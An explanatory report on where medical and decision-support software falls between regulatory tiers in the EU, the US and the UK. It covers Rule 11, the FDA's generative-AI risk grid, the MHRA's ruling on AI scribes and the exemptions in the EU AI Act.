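The last row is nearly empty because software only counts as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, and medical purposes are mostly diagnosing, monitoring and treating. Nearly any program that qualifies therefore provides information for a decision about diagnosis or treatment, which puts it in Class IIa or higher under the rule. The usual example of a Class I product is an app that estimates fertile days for a couple who want to conceive.

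Rule 11 also has no equivalent of IMDRF's role axis. A program that uses breathing measurements and a symptom diary to anticipate asthma attacks is in IMDRF's Category I because it only provides information. Under Rule 11 it is in Class IIa or higher, since someone will use that information to decide on treatment. EU guidance maps the nine IMDRF cells onto EU classes, and none falls below Class IIa.

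On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Rule 11 as part of a wider reform of the device laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the reform's aims as faster access to safe devices and a more competitive industry, with patient safety still the highest priority. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Commission official Al Khayat explained that the software changes are meant to follow IMDRF's categories more closely and stop placing software in high classes when it has little effect on patients. Al Khayat also admitted that putting a matrix into legal wording is "very complicated".

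Lawyers disagree about whether the new words would change much. Crowell & Moring expect lower classes for some devices, "most notably" software, and less work for notified bodies. Solicitors Journal, in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical software to remain in Class IIa or above. Their disagreement supports an objection from COCIR, a European industry body. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* argues that the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation, so neither manufacturers nor authorities can predict a product's class. COCIR has proposed its own wording. Its members would benefit from lower classes, but its complaint about unclear terms holds whether classes rise or fall.

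The proposal is not yet law. The Commission submitted it without an impact assessment, on the grounds that the key features of the existing law stay the same, according to a progress note by the Council of the European Union (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text. The full Parliament had been aiming to vote in early 2027, but the vote is now due in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (25 November 2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text, and until they do, the current Rule 11 applies.

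### FDA's two-axis grid for generative AI

Generative AI is harder to place in any of these schemes because one product can do many things. A chatbot may explain a diagnosis in one message and recommend a dose in the next. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, centred on a new risk grid.

The first axis has four levels for what the software does: giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the usual combination of probability and severity, with autonomy in place of probability.

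Innolitics, a firm that builds and advises on such products, gives the fullest account of FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive information, while urging a patient to seek emergency care directs action. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department or on how to adjust long-acting insulin is high, even though the software only provides words. Among autonomous systems, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

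FDA treats an output's directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even without words like "should" or "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. FDA is also considering how a chat might realistically develop, since one that starts with general information can move towards giving instructions.

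The risk also depends on who uses the software. Patients may be less able than doctors to judge an answer, and generalists less able than specialists. For software that decides who needs urgent care, FDA considers the harm from sending too few people to hospital and from sending too many. The first delays treatment, while the second causes anxiety, wastes resources and eventually makes people stop trusting the warnings.

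The grid is a proposal for discussion. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. It also leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Comments closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

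Covington also notes that the grid does not determine whether a product is a device, how its regions correspond to Classes I to III, or how much testing each region would require. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid also doesn't exactly match the four criteria for clinical decision support, although both depend partly on whether the user can judge an output independently. A manufacturer could therefore know exactly where its product falls on the grid without knowing what the law requires.

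There is little precedent for generative AI in regulated medical devices. MedTech Dive reported this autumn that no device on the market used it in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model conducts the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines what the product does. This keeps the model, which is unpredictable, away from the highest-stakes decisions.

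### What a tier changes in practice

A higher tier changes who checks the product, what evidence the manufacturer needs, and what happens after release. The main differences under current law are these:

| Tier | Who checks before sale | Typical evidence | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, exempt decision support | Nobody, under device law | None, under device law | No duties under device law |
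| US Class I | Usually only the manufacturer | The manufacturer's own records | Reports of deaths and serious injuries |
| US Class II | Usually FDA, by comparison with an existing device | Performance tests, sometimes clinical data | The same reports, plus any special controls |
| US Class III | FDA, in a full review | Usually clinical trials | The same reports, plus periodic reports and any studies FDA orders |
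| EU Class I | The manufacturer | Technical file and clinical evaluation | Surveillance report, with updates as needed |
| EU Class IIa | A notified body, which samples technical files | The same, open to outside review | Safety report at least every two years |
| EU Class IIb | A notified body, which samples more closely | The same, open to outside review | Safety report at least once a year |
| EU Class III | A notified body, for every device | Normally a clinical investigation | Safety report at least once a year, with outside review |

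The biggest step in each system is near the bottom, where outside checks begin. Moving from Class IIb to Class IIa means a lighter review, but moving from Class IIa to Class I removes the notified body altogether. This helps explain why companies argue so much about Rule 11 and the American exemption.

Outside checks also require enough reviewers. MedTech Dive reported that the EU had designated 51 notified bodies by October 2025, after early concerns about a shortage. Legislators have given manufacturers until 2027 or 2028, depending on the class, to comply with the current law. When a rule puts nearly all software in Class IIa or above, reviewers spend time on products that IMDRF would place in its lowest category.

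For generative AI, FDA is considering evidence modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first run the finished product through standard tests of its clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and reliability. For AI agents, the tests would check whether the system recognises errors in its tools and stops for human approval before irreversible actions. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from running the software on old patient data to a prospective clinical study. Between these is "shadow deployment", in which the software works on live cases but clinicians don't see its output. Riskier products would need more of this evidence, but many products would not need a prospective study.

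Monitoring matters more for these products because they can change after approval. If the company that supplies the underlying language model updates it, the device can behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. The FDA suggests repeating the original tests periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for gradual decline. Meanwhile, the Commission's proposal would loosen one of the EU's routine checks by ending fixed five-year recertification, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

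FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz points out that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices in the past but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

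Whether the trade is reasonable depends on the product's place on the grid. Monitoring protects later patients by finding errors that have already affected earlier ones. If a chatbot recommends the wrong cream for poison ivy, its manufacturer can correct the advice after a few complaints, and the first patients will have suffered little. A system that starts clot-dissolving treatment in someone with a bleeding brain may kill a patient with its first mistake. In Christiano's terms, the worst single decision does too much harm, however quickly the manufacturer notices and retrains the system.

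## Failures at the lines between medical software tiers

A medical product can move to a different tier without any change to its code. In Britain this happened to AI scribes within fifteen months. An AI scribe, which the National Health Service (NHS) calls ambient voice technology, transcribes a consultation. Many scribes now also use a large language model to summarise the conversation for the patient's record, draft a letter to another doctor, or suggest standard diagnosis codes.

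Doctors want AI scribes because they dislike typing notes, and the British government wants them because it hopes to free up appointments. *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, an article in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), cites local trials in which scribes saved one to two minutes per appointment. By August 2026, 27 different scribes were in use across the health service in England, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

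### How summarising stopped being a medical purpose

In April 2025 NHS England published guidance for organisations that wanted to adopt AI scribes. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported that products which only transcribe were "likely not medical devices", while those that use generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify" and would need registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The wording quoted by Pulse suggests this is because qualified users can easily verify a transcript, whereas NHS England counted summarising as "high functionality".

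NHS England made this position stricter in June. SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, told its members that any AI scribe summarising consultations needed at least Class I status, the lowest class of medical device. That summer the MHRA advised GPs to use only tools registered as medical devices.

Class I status gives less assurance in Britain than this advice might suggest, because the manufacturer declares its own product compliant. Most medical software in Britain also starts in Class I, because the country still uses classification rules from an older EU directive. The EU's Rule 11 now puts nearly all medical software in Class IIa or higher. In Britain, a diagnostic program moves up to Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", meaning that it gives a diagnosis itself, supplies decisive information for one, or is claimed to do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. An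 outside organisation called an approved body has to certify products in Class IIa or higher.

Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told Nolan (2025, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*) that most products in common use had Class I status. He knew of at least one company that was already "scrambling" to start on Class IIa "because they ought to have that", and he suspected many others were doing the same.

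A survey that November, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, found a much less orderly market. It identified 118 products from supplier websites, NHS portals and the MHRA's register. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I status, and the researchers could definitely find only six of them on the register. Of the 118 products, 88 had a statement about data protection, but few offered supporting evidence.

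The survey doesn't show that the other 109 suppliers broke the rules. A supplier can register a product without advertising the fact, and at least 15 of the products weren't accessible to British users. Delaney was also talking only about products in common use. But a GP who tried to follow the MHRA's advice would usually have found no claim to check, and couldn't have confirmed a third of the claims that suppliers did make.

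On 29 July 2026 the MHRA settled the question the other way. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) says that a scribe intended solely to summarise a consultation, for a clinician to check, has no medical purpose and is not a medical device. Drafting letters and discharge summaries, sorting what the patient said into structured lists, and suggesting codes for conditions that someone named aloud also don't make a scribe a medical device. NHS England's technology chief and the MHRA's chief executive told hospital trusts about the decision the same day in NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

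*AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, calls this a clarification of how the MHRA applies existing law rather than a change. The regulations date from 2002, and NHS England had set the Class I requirement for summarising. But the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* points out that suppliers had previously needed Class I registration to join NHS England's official list of scribes. A company that followed the June 2025 instructions registered its summarising tool as a medical device, but thirteen months later the same tool, sold with the same modest claims, was classed as an administrative product.

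### Same software, different status

The MHRA explains its line with nine examples. These pairs show where it falls:

| Not a medical device | Medical device | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to check (Example 2) | Does exactly the same, but the manufacturer says it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes" (Example 7) | The advertising |
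| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to check (Example 2) | Also offers optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments, with a disclaimer (Example 6) | An extra feature |
| Suggests codes for conditions named in the conversation (Example 4) | Suggests diagnoses from the conversation and test results, with little or no reasoning (Example 9) | New clinical information |
| Drafts a discharge summary for the clinician to edit (Example 5) | Saves its own notes unreviewed, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them (Example 8) | Judgement, action and loss of review |

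The first pair is the hardest to reconcile with sorting by stakes, because the MHRA describes the two products as identical in function. If either leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, the patient faces the same danger, but only one manufacturer has to comply with device law.

Treating the two products differently has a reasonable defence. Advertising affects how people use a product, and a doctor who has heard that a scribe guides diagnosis may rely on it more. A company that profits from a medical claim should also have to support it. This is a good argument for regulating the product in Example 7, but it doesn't show that the one in Example 2 is safe.

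The Royal College of Physicians objects to the line between software that summarises conversations and software that supports clinical decisions. It calls scribes "inference machines" because they have to select what matters in a conversation to summarise it. When a summary informs a diagnosis or treatment, the college argues, the software is giving decision support "in all but name".

The MHRA holds that software doesn't have a medical purpose just because it is useful to a doctor. Software that reproduces a medical textbook helps doctors make diagnoses, and a summary of a meeting between specialists may too, but neither is inherently diagnostic. The textbook is a poor comparison for the scribe, because a faithful copy involves no decision about what to leave out. The meeting summary is a closer comparison, but it raises the same doubt as the scribe because it also leaves things out.

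The disagreement is over whether selecting information is a clinical judgement. In its examples, the MHRA asks whether a product is intended to add anything "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". That test catches additions much better than omissions. In a case collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England and reported by The Next Web, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe software left out "null", and the patient was told they had the damage.

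Examples 5 and 8 are much further apart in stakes, and few people would object to regulating Example 8. But they differ in several ways, and Example 6 suggests which difference matters. A scribe that only suggests follow-up is already a device, so the agent in Example 8 would presumably be one even if a doctor had to approve every order. Removing the doctor makes an error far more dangerous, but it doesn't change whether the product is a device.

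How far a scribe acts on its own may not affect its device class, because the two classification rules that the MHRA considers most relevant to scribes don't mention it. It is even less clear whether a scribe counts as a device if it files its summaries without review but orders and suggests nothing. Such a scribe has an administrative purpose, but all five of the MHRA's non-device examples assume that a clinician checks the output, so a supplier couldn't safely rely on them.

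### What Class I registration was worth

Patients lost less in July 2026 than it may seem, because nobody outside the company checks a Class I product before it goes on sale. A case from 2025 shows that the label guarantees little.

A healthy man in his twenties received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he didn't have. Nolan reported that the mistake came from a summary by Annie, Anima Health's tool for processing medical documents. The man had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary listed type 2 diabetes, probable heart disease and several medications, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". Annie was registered as a Class I device, and a clinician was supposed to review its output. An NHS representative said a member of staff had spotted the errors, got distracted, and saved the wrong version.

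The case shows that registration had not included a test of whether Annie's summaries were accurate. The safeguard that failed, human review, is the same one that the MHRA's exempt products depend on. At the time, Anima was seeking Class IIa status, which would have involved an outside assessor. A single case does not show how often such failures happen.

Registration does matter after a product goes on sale, because the maker of a medical device has to monitor its performance, investigate problems and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The maker of an exempt scribe has none of these duties under device law.

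The NHS fills part of the gap. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires the supplier to document its product's safety, whether or not the product is a device, and the adopting organisation to do its own safety assessment. NHS England also still keeps its list of suppliers, so The Next Web goes too far when it writes that there is no England-wide oversight of scribes. However, the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete and endorses none of the products.

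Most of the remaining work falls to customers. The letter to trusts makes users responsible for reviewing and approving anything a scribe produces before they rely on it. Boards should monitor risks, have a process for reviewing new functions, and secure contractual rights to deal with problems, including those that arise when the supplier updates its AI model. The Royal College of Physicians expects that individual clinicians and trusts will carry more of the blame when something goes wrong. Large hospitals may be able to negotiate such contracts and audit the results, but a small GP surgery will find it much harder.

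### Products that outgrow their stated purpose

A line based on intended purpose works best for products that keep doing one thing. The MHRA held a workshop on 5 February 2026 with companies, clinicians, patients and regulators to test how well such a line suits language models. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views, not the agency's policy.

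One of the two products the participants discussed was TORTUS, a scribe that its maker had declared a Class I device. It transcribes consultations, extracts the clinically relevant information and arranges it into notes and letters. The participants tried to find where documentation becomes decision support. They also noted that connecting TORTUS more deeply to patient records could make its errors more severe, since a mistake can then spread beyond one letter.

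The other was Nu, an AI health coach that the online clinic Numan sells as a wellness tool, not a medical device. Numan planned to have Nu explain users' own blood test results. Participants thought Nu would come close to being a medical device once it began interpreting an individual's medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

Most people would regard a suggestion to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice, but participants felt it could become medical advice when given to someone taking medication for obesity. They also couldn't determine from the current rules whether telling a user that they are anaemic, rather than low in iron, counts as a direct diagnosis.

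They did think that phrasing mattered. "You have this disease" suggested that the software was a medical device, while "You may have this disease" did not, because it left the decision with the user. This test is hard to apply to a language model, which can use either sentence on different days. It also relies heavily on the word "may", although a frightened patient could act on both sentences in the same way. In its August discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA took the view that output can direct people without using directive words.

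Users can push a product into another tier. NHS England warns that someone may, even unintentionally, give an AI scribe instructions that produce output beyond the product's intended purpose. A doctor might ask for a tidier summary and receive a list of recommended next steps. The FDA has described a similar drift in chatbot conversations that start with general information and end with instructions.

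Participants in the workshop wanted a product's legal status to depend ultimately on what it actually does and the risks it poses. The MHRA did not go that far in July. It expects manufacturers to design products that stay within their stated purpose, to guard against foreseeable misuse, and to reconsider their legal position whenever they change the product. But it says that misuse and unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes", so an exempt scribe that occasionally produces an unrequested diagnosis doesn't automatically become a device.

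The practical reason for this is that if a single stray answer could change a product's status, no manufacturer could know which rules applied to it, and every general-purpose chatbot might be a medical device. The drawback is that drift is hardest to detect where it matters most. The manufacturer of an exempt product just below the line has no duty under device law to monitor how people use it, so nobody may notice when the product starts performing the functions of a regulated one. Patients are unlikely to recognise the change, and workshop participants suggested relying on clinicians and the health service as "smoke detectors".

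Participants preferred technical restrictions to disclaimers, such as disabling diagnostic answers in a tool that isn't meant to diagnose. They also noted that if a regulated health app refuses to answer, its users may ask a less suitable general-purpose chatbot that has no such restrictions. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice altogether, but a medical device regulator has little power over a product with no stated medical purpose.

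Meanwhile, in its letter of 29 July, the NHS advises organisations to buy scribes that can connect to their patient record systems, whatever the products' legal status, so that they can support more advanced functions later. It expects scribes to start ordering medicines and diagnostic tests. The advice makes commercial sense for the NHS, which doesn't want to replace its software every two years. It also means that many of the scribes now entering service as administrative tools were chosen partly because they can later do more than administrative work.

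### How the American line moved

The United States had loosened a similar line six months earlier, on 6 January 2026, when the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, software that Congress partly exempted from device law in 2016. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the change would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, and *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls the updates "incremental".

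The biggest change concerned software that recommends only one option. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated such software as a device, while software that listed several options could be exempt. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that weren't in the law. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* compares the old and new guidance and finds the result "a bit confusing". Both versions of the guidance say that a specific output or directive fails the legal test, but the new one adds an enforcement exception for cases with only one clinically appropriate option.

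Software may now recommend a particular approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history, under an exemption for cases where only one option is appropriate. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide that a case qualifies. The company that wants the exemption therefore makes the medical judgement on which the exemption depends, before any regulator has looked at the product.

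Some risk scores also benefited from the revision. According to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm AGG, software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can stay outside device regulation unless it uses unvalidated inputs or predicts an imminent event.

The FDA still restricts software for time-critical decisions, but under a different criterion. In 2022 the agency said that such software failed the criterion on recommendations. Critics replied that this criterion doesn't mention time. The agency now says that the software fails the criterion on independent review, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington concludes that the overall approach is the same.

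The new reasoning is better because it explains why urgency matters. The doctor's check justifies the exemption, and a rushed doctor can't perform it. However, the FDA still doesn't define "time-critical". Its guidance treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as regulated and one of general future risk as exempt, but doesn't settle the cases in between. A developer whose program predicts heart attacks within a day might change the period to a month, flag many of the same patients, and argue that the decision is no longer urgent, even though doctors would probably still respond to the alert the same afternoon.

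Under the revision, the FDA will also leave alone software that reads a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis, provided that a health professional reviews and finalises it and the other criteria are met. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* calls this the example most relevant to language models. In Britain, a scribe that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to review is a medical device. The cases aren't identical, because the British examples involve tools that show little of their reasoning or whose makers promote diagnosis as a feature. Still, the two regulators disagree about whether a suggested diagnosis is enough to bring software under device law, and the harm from a wrong diagnosis can't explain the difference.

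Neither version of the American guidance directly addresses AI, even though the FDA promoted the new one as being about AI. Covington points out that the new version doesn't cover how the criteria apply to a chatbot for clinicians or to prescription renewals written by a model. It also adds nothing new on decision support for patients, such as symptom checkers. An earlier draft of the 2022 guidance had proposed not regulating some of those tools, but the FDA dropped the idea from the final version and did not restore it in the new one.

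### Where wellness ends

The FDA revised its policy on general wellness products at the same time. These are products for healthy living, such as activity trackers, and the agency does little to regulate them. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency now indicates that it will not focus its oversight on those that measure physiological parameters such as blood glucose.

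As with scribes, a sensor's status can depend on what its maker says about it. Under the FDA's guidance on decision support, activity monitors and similar products that measure the body are not medical devices unless someone specifically intends or markets them for a medical purpose. But software that analyses a continuous glucose monitor's readings for a doctor can't use the decision support exemption.

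A doctor's glucose software is regulated as a medical device, while a consumer's glucose tracker may avoid that regulation because its intended use is different. The doctor is treating a patient, whereas the consumer is assumed to be only curious about how breakfast affects their glucose. But wellness customers include people with undiagnosed diabetes, and a falsely reassuring reading could lead one of them not to see a doctor. Doctors get the more closely regulated product even though they are better able to recognise an implausible reading.

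A wellness exemption is still sensible for most products, because requiring evidence for every step counter would use up reviewers' time and prevent very little harm. The exemption becomes a problem when a product keeps its wellness label while taking on more medical functions, as Numan's coach would have done by explaining blood tests. The product's harmless history is then a poor guide to its current stakes.

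### What abrupt lines reward

At the lowest tier of medical software, a small change in the wording of a product's description can decide whether device law applies. In Britain, a slightly larger change can decide whether the product needs review by an approved body. Companies therefore have a reason to design and describe their products so that they fall just below the threshold for stricter rules. According to The Next Web, a company that markets its scribe as a passive transcriber avoids a process it would have to complete for a "clinical assistant".

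Regulators reply that they don't rely on the label alone. The MHRA considers instructions, websites, advertisements and sales presentations together, and it doesn't accept a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. In Example 6, the manufacturer describes its scribe as an administrative aid, but its sales material promotes "insight generation" and the interface offers suggested diagnoses. The MHRA calls this a medical device despite two disclaimers. It also tells manufacturers to reduce risk through design first, because warnings are the weakest form of protection.

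This works better against a company whose manual and sales pitch disagree than against one that consistently says too little. The manufacturer in Example 2 makes no medical claims, so the MHRA has no contradiction to find, even if every doctor who buys the scribe uses its summaries to make diagnoses. The MHRA does ask manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product. Read strictly, that could cover some products with understated claims, but the examples don't apply it that way. Someone also has to read the marketing material for each scribe, and the November 2025 survey found 118 of them.

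Designing a product to avoid being classed as a medical device can make it worse. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin aloud and the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy. A scribe could easily warn the doctor, but the warning would be new information meant to influence treatment, so the scribe would probably then count as a medical device. A cautious supplier might leave the feature out and sell a less safe product under lighter rules. The Royal College of Physicians believes that scribes will be most valuable once they can help order tests and share data as part of a larger system, and it worries that the exemption may leave the NHS with tools that can't work together.

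Companies don't always prefer the lower tier, though. While NHS England required Class I status, registration helped suppliers sell to the NHS. Workshop participants worried that companies were using self-certification as a mark of quality, and wanted the MHRA to explain publicly that a device class doesn't guarantee safety. They also proposed that makers of products near the line publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product isn't a device and how they prevent it from becoming one. The MHRA couldn't enforce these statements, but buyers could at least check the product's behaviour against them.

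Companies will thus play down what their products do when a higher tier mainly adds expense, but will readily claim the higher tier when it opens a market and requires little more than a form. Either way, a company's description of its product is weak evidence of how dangerous the product is.

### What the safety evidence can show

Supporters of a light approach can point to the small number of reported incidents. The MHRA collects reports through its Yellow Card scheme, which covers any event in which a medical device injured someone, nearly did so, or affected a person's diagnosis or treatment. In the summer of 2025 the agency searched the database and found no reports about AI scribes. A later count, for the 12 months to the start of May, found five, according to a Health Service Journal story shared by Patient Safety Learning. The reports concerned incorrect information, file-saving errors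 and patient consent.

Five reports is very few for such widely used tools, but it is compatible with almost any level of safety. Suppose that scribes write notes for 10 million consultations a year. If people report every incident, five reports mean one incident in 2 million consultations. If people report only one in 200, there were 1,000 incidents. Experts told the Health Service Journal that they would have expected more reports, and that many providers don't know about the scheme or are too busy to use it.

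Doctors may also see no reason to report. When Pulse covered the MHRA's request to report all suspected inaccuracies, one reader asked why he should report an AI for a slip in a first draft when he wouldn't report himself for one. That's a fair question, but it means the errors doctors catch go uncounted, as do the ones they miss unless a patient notices them later.

Healthwatch England's cases have the opposite weakness. They show that serious errors get past review, but they come from patients who noticed something wrong, so they don't show how common such errors are or whether doctors made fewer when they typed the notes themselves. Besides the lost "null", the cases include a scribe that replaced a drug's name with a similar one and another that recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

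Neither kind of evidence can show whether regulating scribes as devices would prevent harm. That would require comparing similar products under different rules, or the same products before and after a rule change. The decision of July 2026 may allow such a comparison, but it also affects how many incidents are reported. Makers of exempt scribes no longer have a legal duty to report serious incidents to the MHRA, so reports could fall even if the number of injured patients stays the same. A researcher would need a measure that doesn't depend on legal status, such as an audit that checks the notes against recorded consultations.

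Better evidence is coming, but too late for the decision it might have informed. On 6 August 2026, eight days after the MHRA published its guidance, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced an investigation of scribes in hospitals because their implications for patient safety are not fully understood. Mills & Reeve report that the investigation will examine how scribes have harmed or may harm patients and who is accountable for their safety. The results should appear in summer 2027.

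The line between tiers may have moved again by then. On 10 September, an independent commission set up by the MHRA published proposals for regulating AI in healthcare. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that self-declared Class I status leaves the risks and benefits of many AI products poorly understood, and that some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. It wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a new classification system that accounts for clinical risk and for how products change over their lifetime.

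The commission also proposes approving devices in stages. Under this plan, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates, a new model would first work under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as evidence of its safety accumulated. This would make the line between approved and unapproved devices less sharp and give regulators data from real use before they had to decide on full authorisation. It wouldn't help with a scribe that never enters the approval system because its maker calls it a note-taker. Whether such a scribe has to enter depends on the new definition, which the government has yet to write.

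## Legal exemptions for AI that only assists a decision

Outside medicine, AI laws have to address software that helps with an important decision without making it. For example, an AI tool might read each job applicant's CV and cover letter and write a one-paragraph summary for the recruiter, who decides whom to interview. That decision can change someone's career, even though the tool only summarises the application.

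The most detailed rules for such tools are in the EU's AI Act. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, public benefits and law enforcement. Software intended for a listed use is normally classed as high-risk. It is still allowed, but its provider, usually the company that sells it, must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, design for human oversight and meet accuracy and security requirements. In hiring, the list covers analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as its example.

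### The four exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6*, the text of the law, gives four conditions for this, and a provider needs to meet only one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply them:

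| Exemption | Example that qualifies | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Polishing a text that someone has already drafted | Checking a decision and proposing a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Spotting anomalies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
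| A preparatory task for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The exemption for detecting patterns gives the software the most influence, because its findings may lead a person to reopen a decision. The software has to explain the discrepancy it found, and the person has to reconsider the evidence properly before changing the decision.

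The general rule and the four conditions are not fully consistent. According to the Commission, a provider that meets one condition doesn't have to show separately that its system is safe, and the exemption can apply even if some risk remains. But the Commission also wants the conditions read in light of the general rule about material influence, and read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A vendor can therefore argue that its tool is exempt because it does a preparatory task, while an authority can reply that the tool influences the decision too much for its task to count as preparatory.

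The Commission says a provider can't exempt a high-risk system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The work people do can still help show that a task is procedural or preparatory. British regulators treat AI medical scribes differently. A summarising tool can fall outside medical device law partly because a clinician checks its output.

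### Where a CV summariser falls

None of the Commission's hiring examples is a summariser, so its provider has to reason from tools that resemble it.

Two of the exemptions clearly don't apply, because the tool works on live applications rather than past decisions, and the recruiter hasn't finished any work that it could improve. The Commission also says an improvement must not change the rights or position of the people affected, and a bad summary can lose an applicant an interview. This weakens any argument from a vendor that the applicant's CV is finished human work and the summary improves it.

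The exemption for procedural tasks is more promising, since it covers software that changes the format, structure or presentation of data. A summary does that, but it also leaves out information, which requires a judgment about what the recruiter needs to know. In its example of visa files, the Commission lets software convert and file documents only if it doesn't hide any or label them by usefulness. A summariser can reduce a cover letter to half a sentence without ever labelling it "less useful".

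The exemption for preparatory tasks has a similar gap. It covers general information that supports a decision, but not a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". A CV summary is neither, because it concerns a particular applicant but might not recommend anything. The tool that finds legal provisions for a benefits claim qualifies because it doesn't analyse the claim, whereas a summariser does analyse the application.

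The Commission's closest examples are a tool that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, which is exempt, and one that produces "competence profiles that condition shortlisting", which is high-risk. (The draft calls the database tool's task narrow and procedural but cites the clause on preparatory tasks, so even its authors seem to have found the two hard to separate.) Small changes in the summariser's design would move it from one towards the other:

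| What the recruiter receives | Likely status under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's employment history, unaltered | Not high-risk | It presents facts without evaluating them |
| Degrees, licences and past employers in fixed fields | Probably exempt | It resembles the CV database |
| A paragraph on the main points of the application | Unclear | The tool decides which points matter |
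| A paragraph on how well the applicant matches the job | High-risk | It compares the applicant with the selection criteria |
| The same paragraph with a score | High-risk | It evaluates the applicant |

Most people would expect a summariser to write a paragraph on the main points, and the draft doesn't settle whether that is exempt. An example about job descriptions suggests one way to decide. Software is exempt if it writes up tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen, but not if it chooses the qualifications itself. By analogy, a summariser would have a better claim to exemption if the recruiter told it exactly what to extract. But a tool that searches for candidates is high-risk even when recruiters set all the criteria, because it produces the shortlist.

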